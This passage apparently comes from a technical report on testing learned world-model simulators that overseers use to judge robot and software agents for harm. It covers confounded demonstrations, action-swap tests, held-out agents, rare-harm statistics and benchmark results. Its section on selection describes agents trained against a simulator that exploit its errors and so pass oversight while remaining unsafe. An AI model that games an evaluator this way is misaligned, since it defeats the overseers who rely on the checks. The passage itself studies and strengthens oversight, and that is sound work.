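If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the simulator can lower its training loss by using the action, though the reduction may be small. If the expert chooses the wrong heater setting 1 percent of the time, ignoring the heater raises the usual training loss, the average of −log(probability assigned to what happened), by only 7 percent when the boiler is cool. If the expert is wrong 10 percent of the time, ignoring the heater raises the loss by 66 percent. This may partly explain why Ghosh's simulators improved so much when the expert data contained more noise.

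Bateman and colleagues add that tasks requiring precision allow little such variation. If a small change in the action would cause failure, successful demonstrations have to look alike. Expert records therefore tend to contain the least information about the effects of actions in situations where the choice of action matters most.

The training method can also keep a simulator from learning the effects of actions. Some simulators learn to predict a compressed description of the recorded future, which a second network produces from a trajectory that already includes the action's effect. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) warns that the predictor can solve this task without ever using the action it receives.

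### When the demonstrator knew more than the simulator

Records can contain every action and still be misleading if the demonstrator had information that the simulator lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. A model trained on these records predicts a prize whichever box an agent opens, but an agent that doesn't know where the prize is will find it only half the time.

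This is called confounding, because the prize's location influences both the action and the outcome. The coverage calculation doesn't detect it. Each choice makes up half of the records, so an agent that always opens box 1 has a concentrability coefficient of only 2.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events. They were discussing agents that imitate an expert, but the same reasoning applies to a simulator.

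The problem also remains when the expert is imperfect. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the rest pay out 25 percent. The best machine changes between attempts. The expert knows which machine is best, and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the records don't identify the best machine, the one the expert plays first appears to pay out 55 percent of the time, whereas a machine chosen without the expert's knowledge would pay out 35 percent.

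Replacing half of the records with random plays would reduce the apparent payout to 45 percent, still above the correct 35 percent that random plays alone would give. An overseer who mixes expert and random data should therefore label the source of each record, so that engineers can estimate an action's effect from the random records where the two sources disagree. If possible, the overseer should also record whatever the expert could see.

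The error could be dangerous in driving. A driver might brake for a cyclist whom the car's camera can't see and accelerate when the road is clear. When the overseer asks what would happen if the car accelerated, the simulator may predict a clear road, because the road was usually clear after drivers accelerated in the records. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), avoiding this error requires that the recorded action carry no information about the world beyond what is already in the history.

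An overseer investigating a past incident may ask what would have happened had the car accelerated. If the cyclist later came into view, the simulator should use that fact in its prediction, but it can't if it receives only the history before the action.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal to test whether simulators learn the effects of actions well enough to predict what a familiar action will do in a familiar situation when the two rarely occurred together in the records. In one task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. When the recorded expert is far from the block, it usually moves towards it. So although the records include places far from the block and movements in every direction, they include few movements away from the block that start far from it.

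They trained simulators on four existing tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals. The physics stayed the same.

| Original task | Variant | New goal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | TR-Route | Follow a triangular route | Free movement |
| Push-T | Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | Free movement |
| Push-T | Stack-T | Put the block across the outline to make a plus shape | Contact |
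| Push-T | Push-T Antigoal | Push the block away from the outline | Contact |
| Insert a peg in a box | Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Free movement |
| Insert a peg in a box | Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and place it elsewhere | Contact |
| Pick up and place a cube | Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Free movement |
| Pick up and place a cube | Cube-Diagonal | Hold the cube by opposite edges instead of its faces | Contact |

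To confirm that the parts were familiar, the team compared each variant with its original task on every relevant factor, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action. Each factor had to pass three checks:

- At least 99 percent of its values had to lie within the range of the training data. The team left this check out for angles that wrap around.
- At least 95 percent had to be no further from the training average than the 99th percentile of the training data, measured in a way that allows for the spread and correlation of the data.
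- At least 95 percent had to be in regions where the training data were at least as dense as at their own 1st percentile.

Every factor passed its separate check. The team then estimated the density of the training data over all factors and the action together, and measured how much of each variant fell in regions where the full combination was common. They added this measure because a variant could pass every separate check and still score low on it.

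#### Results with the true state

Five of the models worked from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict compressed descriptions of future images, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the images themselves. Three simpler models received the true positions and angles instead, so they did not have to interpret images. Two were transformers that differed in how they took in the action, and the third was a small version of DriftWorld.

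The next table shows the true-state models' error over five steps as a multiple of their error on the original task, so 1 means no change. The last column gives the first transformer's success rate when a planner used it to choose actions.

| Variant | First transformer | Second transformer | Small DriftWorld | Planning success, original task to variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 100% to 100% |
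| Avoid-T | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 93% to 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 74% to 92% |
| Cube-Hop | 14 | 30 | 0.06 | 30% to 95% |
| Stack-T | 476 | 116 | 70 | 93% to 71% |
| Push-T Antigoal | 52 | 13 | 20 | 93% to 81% |
| Extract-Peg | 54 | 20 | 3.6 | 74% to 17% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 940 | 1,026 | 0.58 | 30% to 19% |

In the free-movement variants, all three models planned about as well as on the original task or better. Their prediction accuracy mostly didn't drop either, except on Cube-Hop, where both transformers became much less accurate. A planner can tolerate these errors because it needs to find only one of many routes to the goal, but an overseer can't, because it has to predict where a particular agent will go.

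In the contact variants, the transformers' error rose by a factor of between 13 and about 1,000. These ratios depend partly on how accurate a model was to begin with. The small DriftWorld appears to do better on Cube-Diagonal than on the original cube task, but its error on the original task was already about 1,000 times the transformers'. On Cube-Diagonal, all three models had a mean squared error between about 0.03 and 0.05. Holding a cube by its edges is also arguably a new kind of contact, not just a new combination, so the largest ratios may overstate how badly the transformers recombine what they have learned.

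#### Results with images

The image models had additional problems, because a new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in training. On Avoid-T, where all the true-state models succeeded in at least 99 percent of attempts, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85 to 27 percent and DINO-WM's from 74 to 11 percent. DriftWorld's fell from 43 percent to zero, even though its prediction error was lower than on Push-T. Error averaged over an image can be low even when the model mispredicts a small detail that determines success.

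Sensorimotor World Model kept its 85 percent success rate on Avoid-T. It is trained partly to infer each action from the states before and after it, which forces its image representations to retain what the agent can control. But its success rate fell to 32 percent on Stack-T, so retaining this information did not ensure that it predicted contact correctly.

#### Measuring action sensitivity

Nam and colleagues also tested directly whether LeWorldModel used the action. They held the recorded state fixed, replaced the action with each of a set of alternatives, and measured how far the model's internal representation moved:

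S(s) = average over alternative actions a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here φ is the representation, a is the recorded action, and the double bars denote distance. S is zero if changing the action has no effect.

For simple movement, the team used nine actions in a three-by-three grid. The actions in the peg task are motor commands, and evenly spaced commands don't produce evenly spaced movements. The team therefore tried commands from the data and selected nine that moved the hand to roughly evenly spaced places.

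In all four original tasks, sensitivity was lower where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. In Push-T, for example, it was lower in regions where the expert usually heads for the block. We would expect this if the model partly relied on the expert's habits. But low sensitivity can also be correct. A gripper close to a table can't move down much, so a command to move down should have little effect. Low sensitivity therefore shows where the overseer needs to check what the actions really do.

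### Running an action-swap test

An overseer can turn this measurement into a test:

1. Choose recorded states that were not used in training, including some close to known hazards.
2. For each state, choose several alternative actions. Include doing nothing and whatever the overseer would do to intervene.
3. Predict the outcome of each action. If the simulator involves chance, generate several outcomes per action, because two runs with the same action may also differ.
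4. Calculate how much the predictions differ between actions, and mark the states where they hardly differ.
5. Return the real system or a sandbox to the same state and carry out the same actions. Start with the marked states and those near hazards.
6. Compare the predicted differences between outcomes with the real ones.

The first four steps need no new data, but they are not enough, because a simulator can respond to an action and still respond incorrectly. Suppose a robot on square 4 of the platform can step forward or stay put. One simulator predicts that stepping forward takes it to square 5, and another predicts square 3. Changing the action moves each prediction by one square, so both simulators are equally sensitive to the action.

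*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) suggests two ways to detect that a simulator has not learned the effects of actions. An overseer can check whether the predicted difference between two outcomes points in the same direction as the real difference, or whether the simulator's prediction matches the real outcome of an action better than it matches the outcomes of other actions. The study also found that its environment and its observation method both weakened the effects of actions before the predictor received any data. An overseer should therefore check that the recorded observations show a difference at all before attributing low sensitivity to the simulator.

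Step 5 follows a protocol that *Kairos* (2026) proposes for future work. The predictions should match on what matters for the decision, such as whether the gripper makes stable contact or the task fails, but they don't have to match every pixel. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, likewise recommend auditing how predictions respond to changes in action, since the usual measures of image quality and task success don't test this. They also expect trade-offs between predicting the state and predicting the effects of such changes accurately, so minimising one kind of error may increase the other.

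Near a hazard, the overseer may have to use a safer stand-in, which leaves the prediction at the hazard itself unverified.

### More data or better rules

Researchers disagree about what to do when a simulator fails these tests. Hansen and Wang treat the failures mainly as gaps in coverage, and Bateman and colleagues also focus on collecting records in which actions make a difference. Nam and colleagues argue that covering every combination is unrealistic, and that it is unnecessary if the simulator learns local mechanisms, which are rules that each determine one part of the next state from the few things that affect it.

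They prove that a simulator will handle new combinations under these conditions:

- The state contains everything relevant, and the environment works the same way for the new agent.
- In each regime, such as free movement, contact or grasping, each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action.
- The simulator has learned these rules correctly for the inputs in its training data and can tell which regime applies.
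- The new agent's behaviour gives each rule only inputs that the training data cover in the same regime.

If rule k is wrong by at most ε_k on its training inputs, the whole prediction is wrong by at most √(ε₁² + ε₂² + …), even for combinations that never appeared in training.

For example, a gripper can be in ten positions on a track, a cube beside the track can be in ten, and a lamp can have ten brightness levels. The gripper can move left, move right or stay, which makes 3,000 combinations of state and action. While the gripper isn't touching the cube, its movement depends only on its own position and the action, which gives 30 possible inputs. The cube and the lamp stay as they are, with ten possible inputs each. Thirty well-chosen records could therefore cover every input to all three rules. If each rule is wrong by at most 0.01, the whole prediction is wrong by at most about 0.017.

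Contact requires more data because the cube's movement during contact also depends on the gripper. If the gripper has only pushed the cube from the left, the records don't cover a push from the right, even if they separately include the gripper to the right of the cube and the gripper moving left.

The condition also doesn't help with the boiler. The boiler's next temperature depends on both its current temperature and the heater, so both belong to the same rule. The expert's records contain only two of the four combinations of temperature and heater setting, so someone still has to record the other two or know in advance how heaters work.

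The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Hansen and Wang showed that new data improved predictions on unfamiliar tasks, but not that a simulator with better rules would have needed the same data. Nam and colleagues showed that current simulators fail on new combinations of familiar parts. The better results in free movement, where the rules are simpler, fit their argument. But they used their variants only for testing, so we don't know how much training on some of them would have helped. They also didn't test a simulator with sparse rules built in, and they don't claim that expert records alone are enough to learn such rules.

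The two positions are also closer than they seem. Under the definition of coverage used for the concentrability coefficient, a missing combination of state and action is a gap in the data, however familiar its parts are. An overseer still has to decide which gaps can be left unfilled. It seems safer to rely on local rules for free movement and to collect records of the contacts that could cause harm. Neither approach fixes confounding unless the overseer also obtains the hidden information or records in which the actions don't depend on it.

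### Giving more weight to rare actions

The cheapest remedy is to use existing records differently. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each record's influence on training by

(how often a chosen policy would take this action here) / (how often the behaviour policy took it)

The chosen policy initially takes every action equally often. If there were four actions and the expert took one of them 1 percent of the time, each record of that action would get a weight of 0.25/0.01, or 25. Training can then continue with weights based on the actions a planner considers. An overseer could instead base the weights on the actions of the agent under review.

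Giving more weight to records of rare actions penalises the simulator more for ignoring those actions. But if the expert never took an action, there is no record to reweight, and if the expert took it only twice, training will depend heavily on those two records.

### Training on altered actions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, trained a robot video model on actions with no recorded outcome, much as Tu and colleagues did with HF-WM. They first trained it on 2,232 hours of recordings and then did the following:

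1. They took a recorded arm movement and shifted its end point. Software computed a new path from the same starting position and the joint movements needed to follow it. The team kept only movements the robot could physically make.
2. The model generated several videos of the result.
3. A second model scored each video for defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction. It had learned to do this from 31,600 videos, which included real recordings and generated videos that people had labelled.
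4. Reinforcement learning made videos with fewer predicted defects more likely. For unaltered actions, the team also rewarded similarity to the real video, so that ordinary predictions would not get worse.

They tested the model on 160 altered movements across 54 tasks. Three people judged every video without knowing which model had produced it.

| Model | Videos with object defects | Videos with interaction defects | How closely the gripper followed the commanded path |
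|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue before training on altered actions | 31.9 percent | 48.1 percent | 0.874 |
| DreamTrue after it | 3.1 percent | 6.3 percent | 0.883 |
| GE-Sim 2.0, another robot video model | 3.8 percent | 7.5 percent | 0.782 |

The first row shows the limit of the action-swap test. The gripper already went where the altered action sent it, so this model would have passed a test that measured only the robot's movement. But objects responded implausibly in almost half of the videos.

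The additional training clearly reduced those defects, but it isn't the only way to reduce them. GE-Sim 2.0 had a similar defect rate, and with 160 videos per model, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. DreamTrue had a clearer advantage in following the commanded path.

The team also checked whether DreamTrue predicted the right outcomes. Four robot policies made 240 attempts at three tasks that use two robot arms in a physics simulator, and 144 failed. DreamTrue showed 12 of those failures as successes, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. Its estimates of the success rate were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World.

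This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the altered actions, because it omits DreamTrue's earlier version. The models also had the advantage of receiving the full sequence of actions from each completed attempt, as in the test of HF-WM.

As with HF-WM, the scoring rewards outcomes that look plausible, whether or not they are likely. Li and colleagues also note that when something blocks the camera's view, their method may reward an outcome that looks right but is physically wrong.

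### Telling the simulator who is acting

A simulator of limited size can't be equally accurate everywhere. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting it to the policy under review. One network turns the trajectory so far into a compact description of the policy, which the simulator uses along with the state and action. The description is also trained to predict the policy's next action, so that it captures how the policy behaves.

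For a two-legged robot, the simulator could make somewhat different predictions for a policy that jumps than for one that runs. For a policy that jogs, it might combine what it learned from walking and running.

The team compared the policy-conditioned simulator with an ordinary one on 11 datasets from benchmarks for judging unseen policies. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, its average error in predicted return was about 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary simulator. The average correlation between predicted and real policy rankings was about 0.65, compared with 0.37. However, on both datasets for a four-legged robot, the policy-conditioned simulator's correlation was close to zero, so its ranking of those policies was nearly useless.

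Another experiment varied the diversity of the data. The team trained the simulators on an agent's training records up to the point where the agent reached 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of a target level of performance, then tested them on 11 unseen policies. Errors fell for both simulators as the records became more diverse, and the policy-conditioned one improved more. The more diverse sets also contained more skilled behaviour, so diversity may not explain all of the improvement.

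Using a larger network without policy conditioning achieved much of the same benefit. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.51 for the ordinary simulator, 0.26 for a larger version of it and 0.19 for the policy-conditioned simulator. Chen and colleagues say extra capacity did not bring significant improvement, but by these figures it closed more than three quarters of the gap between the ordinary and policy-conditioned simulators. An overseer should probably try a larger ordinary simulator before a policy-conditioned one.

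The method could also make it harder to tell whether the simulator uses the action. The policy description helps predict the next action, so a simulator could fit varied records by predicting what the policy usually does instead of using the action it receives. The experiments did not test for this, but an overseer can by keeping the policy description fixed during an action-swap test.

The gain from adapting to a new policy first grew as that policy became less like those in the training data, then declined. Adapting may therefore help little with an agent unlike all the recorded ones.

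### Equalising errors across demonstrators

Ordinary training can produce a simulator that is accurate for one demonstrator and poor for another. Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a method called risk extrapolation to discourage this. It adds a penalty when the simulator's losses differ between demonstrators:

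total loss = (loss on demonstrator 1 + loss on demonstrator 2 + …) + β × variance of those losses

Suppose one simulator has losses of 0.10 and 0.50 on two demonstrators, and another has losses of 0.30 and 0.35. The first has the lower sum, so ordinary training selects it. With β at 20, the totals become 1.40 and about 0.66, so training selects the second. The only information the method needs about the demonstrators is a label showing who produced each record.

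Clark and colleagues tested risk extrapolation on three simulated walking or running bodies. For each body, they built novice, mixed and experienced datasets, each with records from five trained agents. They tested the simulators on agents that had supplied no training data. Risk extrapolation improved both average and worst-case accuracy for every body and dataset. Predictions were least accurate after training on experienced agents alone, and risk extrapolation improved them most in that case.

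The effect on task scores was less clear. In six of the nine cases, the best policy came from a simulator trained with the penalty, but the simulators that generalised best did not reliably produce the best policies. When the team started simulated rollouts from states in other agents' records, they could not learn a good policy with any setting.

The improvement in worst-case accuracy matters more to an overseer than the task scores, because uneven errors can reverse the ranking of two agents. But the penalty can also reduce the variance by making predictions worse for the demonstrator who was easiest to predict, so the overseer should also check the loss for each demonstrator. The penalty can't supply data on actions that no demonstrator took.

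## Testing on unseen agents and deciding when to rely on the simulator

A simulator can pass every action-swap test and still mispredict a new agent, because that agent may reach situations the tests didn't cover. The most direct test is to run agents that supplied none of the training data in both the simulator and the real environment, then compare the results.

### Holding out whole agents

Engineers usually test a model on records they set aside at random. On the platform, they might train on 900 attempts by each of ten robots and test on 100 more by each. The training data would then already include every test robot's habits and the squares it visits. To learn how the simulator handles a new robot, the engineers should train on eight of the robots and test on the other two.

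Benchmarks don't always test simulators on unseen agents. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the WMBench benchmark from 2,989 trajectories on eight robot tasks. About half came from people operating the robot and half from checkpoints of a robot policy. They kept every test episode out of the training data, but their rules allow the same policy to produce both training and test episodes. A good score therefore shows that a simulator can handle new episodes, but not necessarily new agents.

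Agents with different names may be near copies, such as two checkpoints from one training run or two language models with the same base. If the overseer expects agents from unfamiliar developers, the engineers should hold out every agent from at least one developer. Training on earlier versions and testing on later ones is enough if the overseer will only judge updates to a familiar agent.

The held-out agents should resemble the ones the overseer will judge, including harmful ones. For the platform, they might include a competent robot from another workshop, a clumsy one that hesitates near the wall, and one that goes off the edge onto a mat. For software, the harmful agents can run in a copy of the system. If the test leaves out harmful agents, it can only show that the simulator is accurate about agents that would have been safe anyway.

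The engineers need two groups of held-out agents. They can use one group to choose settings and warning thresholds, but they should save the other for the final test. If they adjust the simulator each time they see the results of that test, the agents in the second group are no longer really unseen.

### Running matched attempts

Ma and colleagues' test procedure needs little change to suit an overseer:

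1. Run each held-out agent in the real environment or a trusted sandbox. Record the starting state, the instruction and what happened.
2. Start the simulator from the same state. Let the agent choose each action from the simulated observations until the attempt ends.
3. Label the real and simulated attempts by the same rules, preferably with labellers who don't know how the matching attempt ended.
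4. Compare the labels.

In the second step, the agent should choose its own actions, because replaying the actions from the real attempt, as in the test of HF-WM, would make the test easier.

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't reproduce every attempt if chance plays a part. The engineers should therefore repeat the real attempts from the same starting states and compare the two sets of real results. If those differ by 5 percentage points, a 5-point difference between the simulator and either set may also be due to chance.

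Ma and colleagues also give a sensible way to score individual attempts. People rated each simulated attempt from 0 to 3, and an attempt with the right outcome but distorted images scored higher than a clean video with the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues found that a simulator's value for judging policies depended mainly on whether it kept following the actions over long rollouts, and less on how realistic it looked over short ones.

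### Looking behind the average

A simulator can predict success rates well while misidentifying which attempts succeed. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a test on seven policies and 105 real attempts, in which the predicted success rates were off by an average of only 4.76 percentage points. The reported percentages imply that 9 of the 105 attempts really succeeded. The simulator showed success in 10 attempts, which is close to the real total, but only 3 of those had really succeeded. The other 7 were among the 96 attempts that failed.

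Success was the rare event in that test. The same arithmetic applies in oversight, where the rare event is usually harm. A simulator could miss two thirds of the harmful attempts and still estimate the harm rate almost perfectly, if it raised false alarms about a similar number of harmless ones.

Errors can also cancel across tasks and policies. When Li and colleagues tested DreamTrue, its predicted success rates for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Because some predictions were too high and others too low, its predicted overall success rate was off by only 0.42 points.

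For each kind of agent, the overseer should therefore calculate the share of real harms that the simulator missed and the share of harmless attempts that it showed as harmful. Both figures are needed because a simulator that always predicts harm misses no real harms but shows every harmless attempt as harmful.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and measured how often 12 versions of video models showed a failure. The smaller DreamDojo model did so 48.7 percent of the time, but only 23.1 percent after further training on mostly successful recordings.

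Over the same training, the share of ordinary tasks that the model showed being completed rose from 14 to 92 percent. The earlier version may have looked better at showing failures partly because it rarely showed success. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger DreamDojo model showed only 18 percent of ordinary tasks being completed before the extra training, yet it showed failure after just 12.8 percent of the altered actions, both before and after that training.

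### WorldFailBench

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of real and simulated failures. It tested seven video simulators: Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, BWM, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World and DW05. For each setting, it fine-tuned the simulators for 60,000 steps on shared expert data, then used them to judge policies that often failed.

| Setting | Tasks | Policies | Reference attempts |
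|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, a physics simulator with two robot arms | 20, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug | Three versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data, LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM | 5,000 |
| LIBERO, a physics simulator with one arm | 10, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door | The three versions of π0.5 | 1,500 |
| G1, a real humanoid robot | Sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes | Four versions of a policy for each task | 400 |

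Each policy made 50 attempts at each task in the reference environment, which was either the physics simulator or the real robot. It then made matching attempts in each learned simulator, choosing its actions from the generated images. The comparison included BWM only on RoboTwin. AI models and human experts judged the outcomes of the generated videos, and experts labelled every failure.

Two of the three tests that Zhang and colleagues ran were about how the policy failed. One was to identify whether the failure was in planning (choosing the wrong object or doing things in the wrong order) or in execution (such as dropping the right object). The other was to identify the stage at which the attempt went wrong, such as grasping or placing.

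In the last test, the team checked whether simulators predicted when a small change in the scene would make a policy unreliable. They moved, turned or resized an object in steps until they found neighbouring settings where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed a set of 60 such pairs on each of RoboTwin and LIBERO, remeasured the reference success rates with new runs, and checked whether each simulator predicted the direction and size of the change.

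They also repeated the reference attempts, which gives a fair standard for the simulators. These are the results on RoboTwin:

| Measure | Seven learned simulators | Repeated reference attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Average error in how often planning and execution failures occur | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation across policies of how often each stage fails | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
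| Correct direction when the scene changes | 26 to 76 percent | 95 to 100 percent |

DW05 had the best success-rate correlation, at 0.597, but its correlation for stages was only 0.052. An overseer who chose it for its success-rate correlation would learn almost nothing about where different policies go wrong. In a task where the robot sorts blocks by size, FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66 percent of reference attempts. DreamDojo showed that failure in 6 percent of attempts, and mostly showed the robot failing to place a block instead. Someone using DreamDojo's videos to decide what to fix would work on the wrong part of the policy.

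Near the points where policies began to fail, 95.2 percent of the simulators' responses (400 of 420) understated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut LingBot-VLA-v2's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four simulators predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a 20-point drop.

The 420 responses aren't independent, because all seven simulators were tested on the same 60 pairs. The team also picked those pairs because the reference success rate changed sharply there, so a simulator with uninformative predictions would usually understate the change too. The figure is strong evidence that these simulators miss sharp changes, but weaker evidence that they are always too optimistic. On LIBERO, some were far too pessimistic. Slightly turning a book lowered one policy's success rate from 100 to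 70 percent, but three simulators predicted zero both before and after the turn.

The average error in planning and execution failures was smaller on the real humanoid, at 9 to 24 points. A2World had the lowest errors for sweeping and GE-Sim for collecting clothes, so an overseer should test simulators on the task in question rather than pick the one with the best overall score.

Every simulator learned from expert data in the final stage of training, so the results fit the concern that simulators learn too little about failure from such data. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train the same simulators on a more varied mix, so we can't tell how much of the error the data caused. They also studied failed tasks, most of which harm nobody, so an overseer would have to add labels for harm.

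*PrimeSim* (2026) reports much better results for another simulator, tested on eight versions of a policy in LIBERO with 300 attempts each. The predicted success rates put all eight in the right order and were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with no error above 7. This comparison was easier in some ways than that of Zhang and colleagues, who calculated correlations within each task. The real success rates ranged from 29 to 85 percent, and each combined ten tasks, so errors on different tasks could cancel. The results show that learned simulators can estimate success rates well in some settings, but they are little evidence that the simulators show the right kinds of failure.

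### How many real attempts are enough

Suppose an agent makes 50 real attempts and causes no harm. If it causes harm with probability p in each attempt, the chance of no harm in 50 attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 0.058. So at 95 percent confidence, the agent could still cause harm in almost 6 percent of attempts.

When no attempt causes harm, the upper limit for small rates is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. About 300 harmless attempts lower the limit to 1 percent, and about 30,000 lower it to one in 10,000. If one of the 300 attempts causes harm, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. The platform's overseer approves a robot only if it reaches square 10 in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, so the overseer would need 59 real attempts in which the robot never reaches that square.

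A simulator is useful mainly because it can run many attempts quickly, such as 30,000 overnight. But extra simulated attempts don't correct the simulator's errors. How far the overseer can trust the simulator depends on how many real harms they have checked against simulated ones.

If the held-out agents caused harm ten times and the simulator showed all ten, it could still miss up to 26 percent of such harms, by the same formula. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the simulator must show all of 59 real harms. The harms should also come from several agents, because one robot that falls 59 times will mostly fall in the same way.

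Ordinary failure rates are also less precise than they look. If a robot fails in 10 percent of attempts, 50 attempts estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. To check that the simulator is accurate to within 5 points, as the platform's specification requires, the overseer would need at least 140 real attempts by each robot, and more if the simulator's error is close to 5 points.

### How much a correlation over a few agents proves

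Papers on robot simulators often report the correlation between predicted and real success rates. The number of attempts matters less here than the number of policies, which is usually small. For HF-WM, Tu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.983 over six policies, without a confidence interval. We can estimate one as follows:

1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a more regular distribution. For 0.983, z is 2.38.
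2. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies. With six policies, it is 0.577.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a range for z of 1.25 to 3.51.
4. Convert the ends of the range back to correlations, which gives 0.85 to 1.00.

An underlying correlation of 0.85 would still be good, but would leave much more room for ranking errors. The interval also assumes that the six policies are independent. If several share a design or training data, the effective sample size is below six and the true interval is wider.

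Yin and colleagues tested 18 policies in *PlayWorld* and found a correlation of 0.88, which has an interval of about 0.69 to 0.95. This correlation is lower than HF-WM's, but it comes from three times as many policies, which chose their own actions in the simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares only three policies, each with five real attempts per task. With three policies, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. Both simulators in that comparison also made the tasks look easier than they were, which a correlation wouldn't show.

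No interval of this kind applies to agents unlike those tested. Testing six benign policies can't show how the simulator would perform on a harmful one, even if the simulated and real success rates agree closely.

### Finding out whether more variety would help

If the simulator fails the test, the overseer needs to know whether to add more agents to the training data, more records of the same agents, or something else. Plotting error against the number of agents in the training data can help the overseer decide.

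The engineers should keep the total number of records fixed. With 16,000 attempts, they could train one simulator on a single policy, another on two policies with 8,000 attempts each, and so on up to 16 policies. They should repeat each point with different selections of policies, since one unusual policy can make a large difference, and test every simulator on the same held-out agents. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

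| Training policies | Error in failure rate, ordinary agents | Harms missed, harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 70 percent |
| 2 | 9 points | 66 percent |
| 4 | 7 points | 64 percent |
| 8 | 6 points | 63 percent |
| 16 | 6 points | 63 percent |

In both columns, doubling the number of policies no longer improves the results by more than the difference between repeated runs. The engineers can stop adding policies for ordinary agents, but the simulator still misses most of the harm done by harmful agents. More policies of the same kind won't fix this, but a few records of skilled agents with harmful goals might.

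A second plot, which keeps the policies fixed and increases the number of records, shows whether the amount of data is the problem instead. If that line is still falling, the simulator may need more data from the same policies. If neither more data nor more varied policies help, the cause may be the simulator's design or something missing from the observations.

The plateau also depends on the kind of variety engineers add. Adding checkpoints from one training run may stop helping much sooner than adding agents from different developers, so each kind needs its own line on the plot. The tests on language-model agents described earlier compared training on one agent with training on either two or four. They show that variety can help, but two points per comparison are too few to show where the benefit levels off.

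### Why a passing simulator can fail after training

A test on held-out agents measures the simulator's errors on agents that were chosen independently of those errors. If a developer then uses the simulator to select or train an agent, the simulator's errors affect which agent the developer ends up with.

For example, a developer might have 1,000 versions of an agent, each of which fails in 10 percent of attempts. The simulator's predicted failure rates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A test on randomly chosen versions would show no bias and an average error of about 2.4 points. But if the developer picks the version with the lowest predicted failure rate, that prediction will be about 0.3 percent, while the version will still fail in 10 percent of attempts. Even with only ten versions, the lowest predicted rate would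 be about 5.4 percent.

Training inside the simulator is a stronger kind of selection because each small change to the policy builds on the last. It can lead to model exploitation, and Wang and colleagues add that an agent trained this way can keep the model's biases after it stops using the model. This happened to the policies that Yin and colleagues trained in their demonstration-only simulator.

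The overseer can test for this by training an agent against a copy of the simulator and adding that agent to the held-out group. On the platform, engineers could train a robot to walk as far forward as possible without the simulator predicting a fall. If the simulator has wrongly learned that the floor continues past square 10, this robot will probably find the error much sooner than an ordinary robot would. After the engineers correct the simulator, they need to train a new robot against it, because the old one was trained to find errors only in the earlier version.

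It also helps to keep the simulator used for judging away from anyone training the agent. A second simulator trained on the same records isn't a good substitute, since it may have the same gaps. In either case, the final agent needs to be tested on new attempts outside the simulator, and the developer should tell the overseer how many earlier versions the simulator rejected.

### Penalties for uncertainty

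Researchers who train agents on fixed records have long tried to keep them away from the simulator's errors. In 2020, Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which trains several models on the same records. Each model predicts the next state and how far the real one might vary from that prediction. MOPO takes the largest of these predicted spreads as its measure of uncertainty and subtracts a penalty based on it:

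adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

If a step has a predicted reward of 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and λ is 4, the adjusted reward is −1. The agent learns to avoid that step unless it leads to something much better. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, ends the simulated attempt with a large penalty as soon as the models' predictions differ by more than a set amount.

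Ni and colleagues argue against using such penalties everywhere, because they can keep an agent from finding anything better than the recorded behaviour. Their method has no penalty and just stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data.

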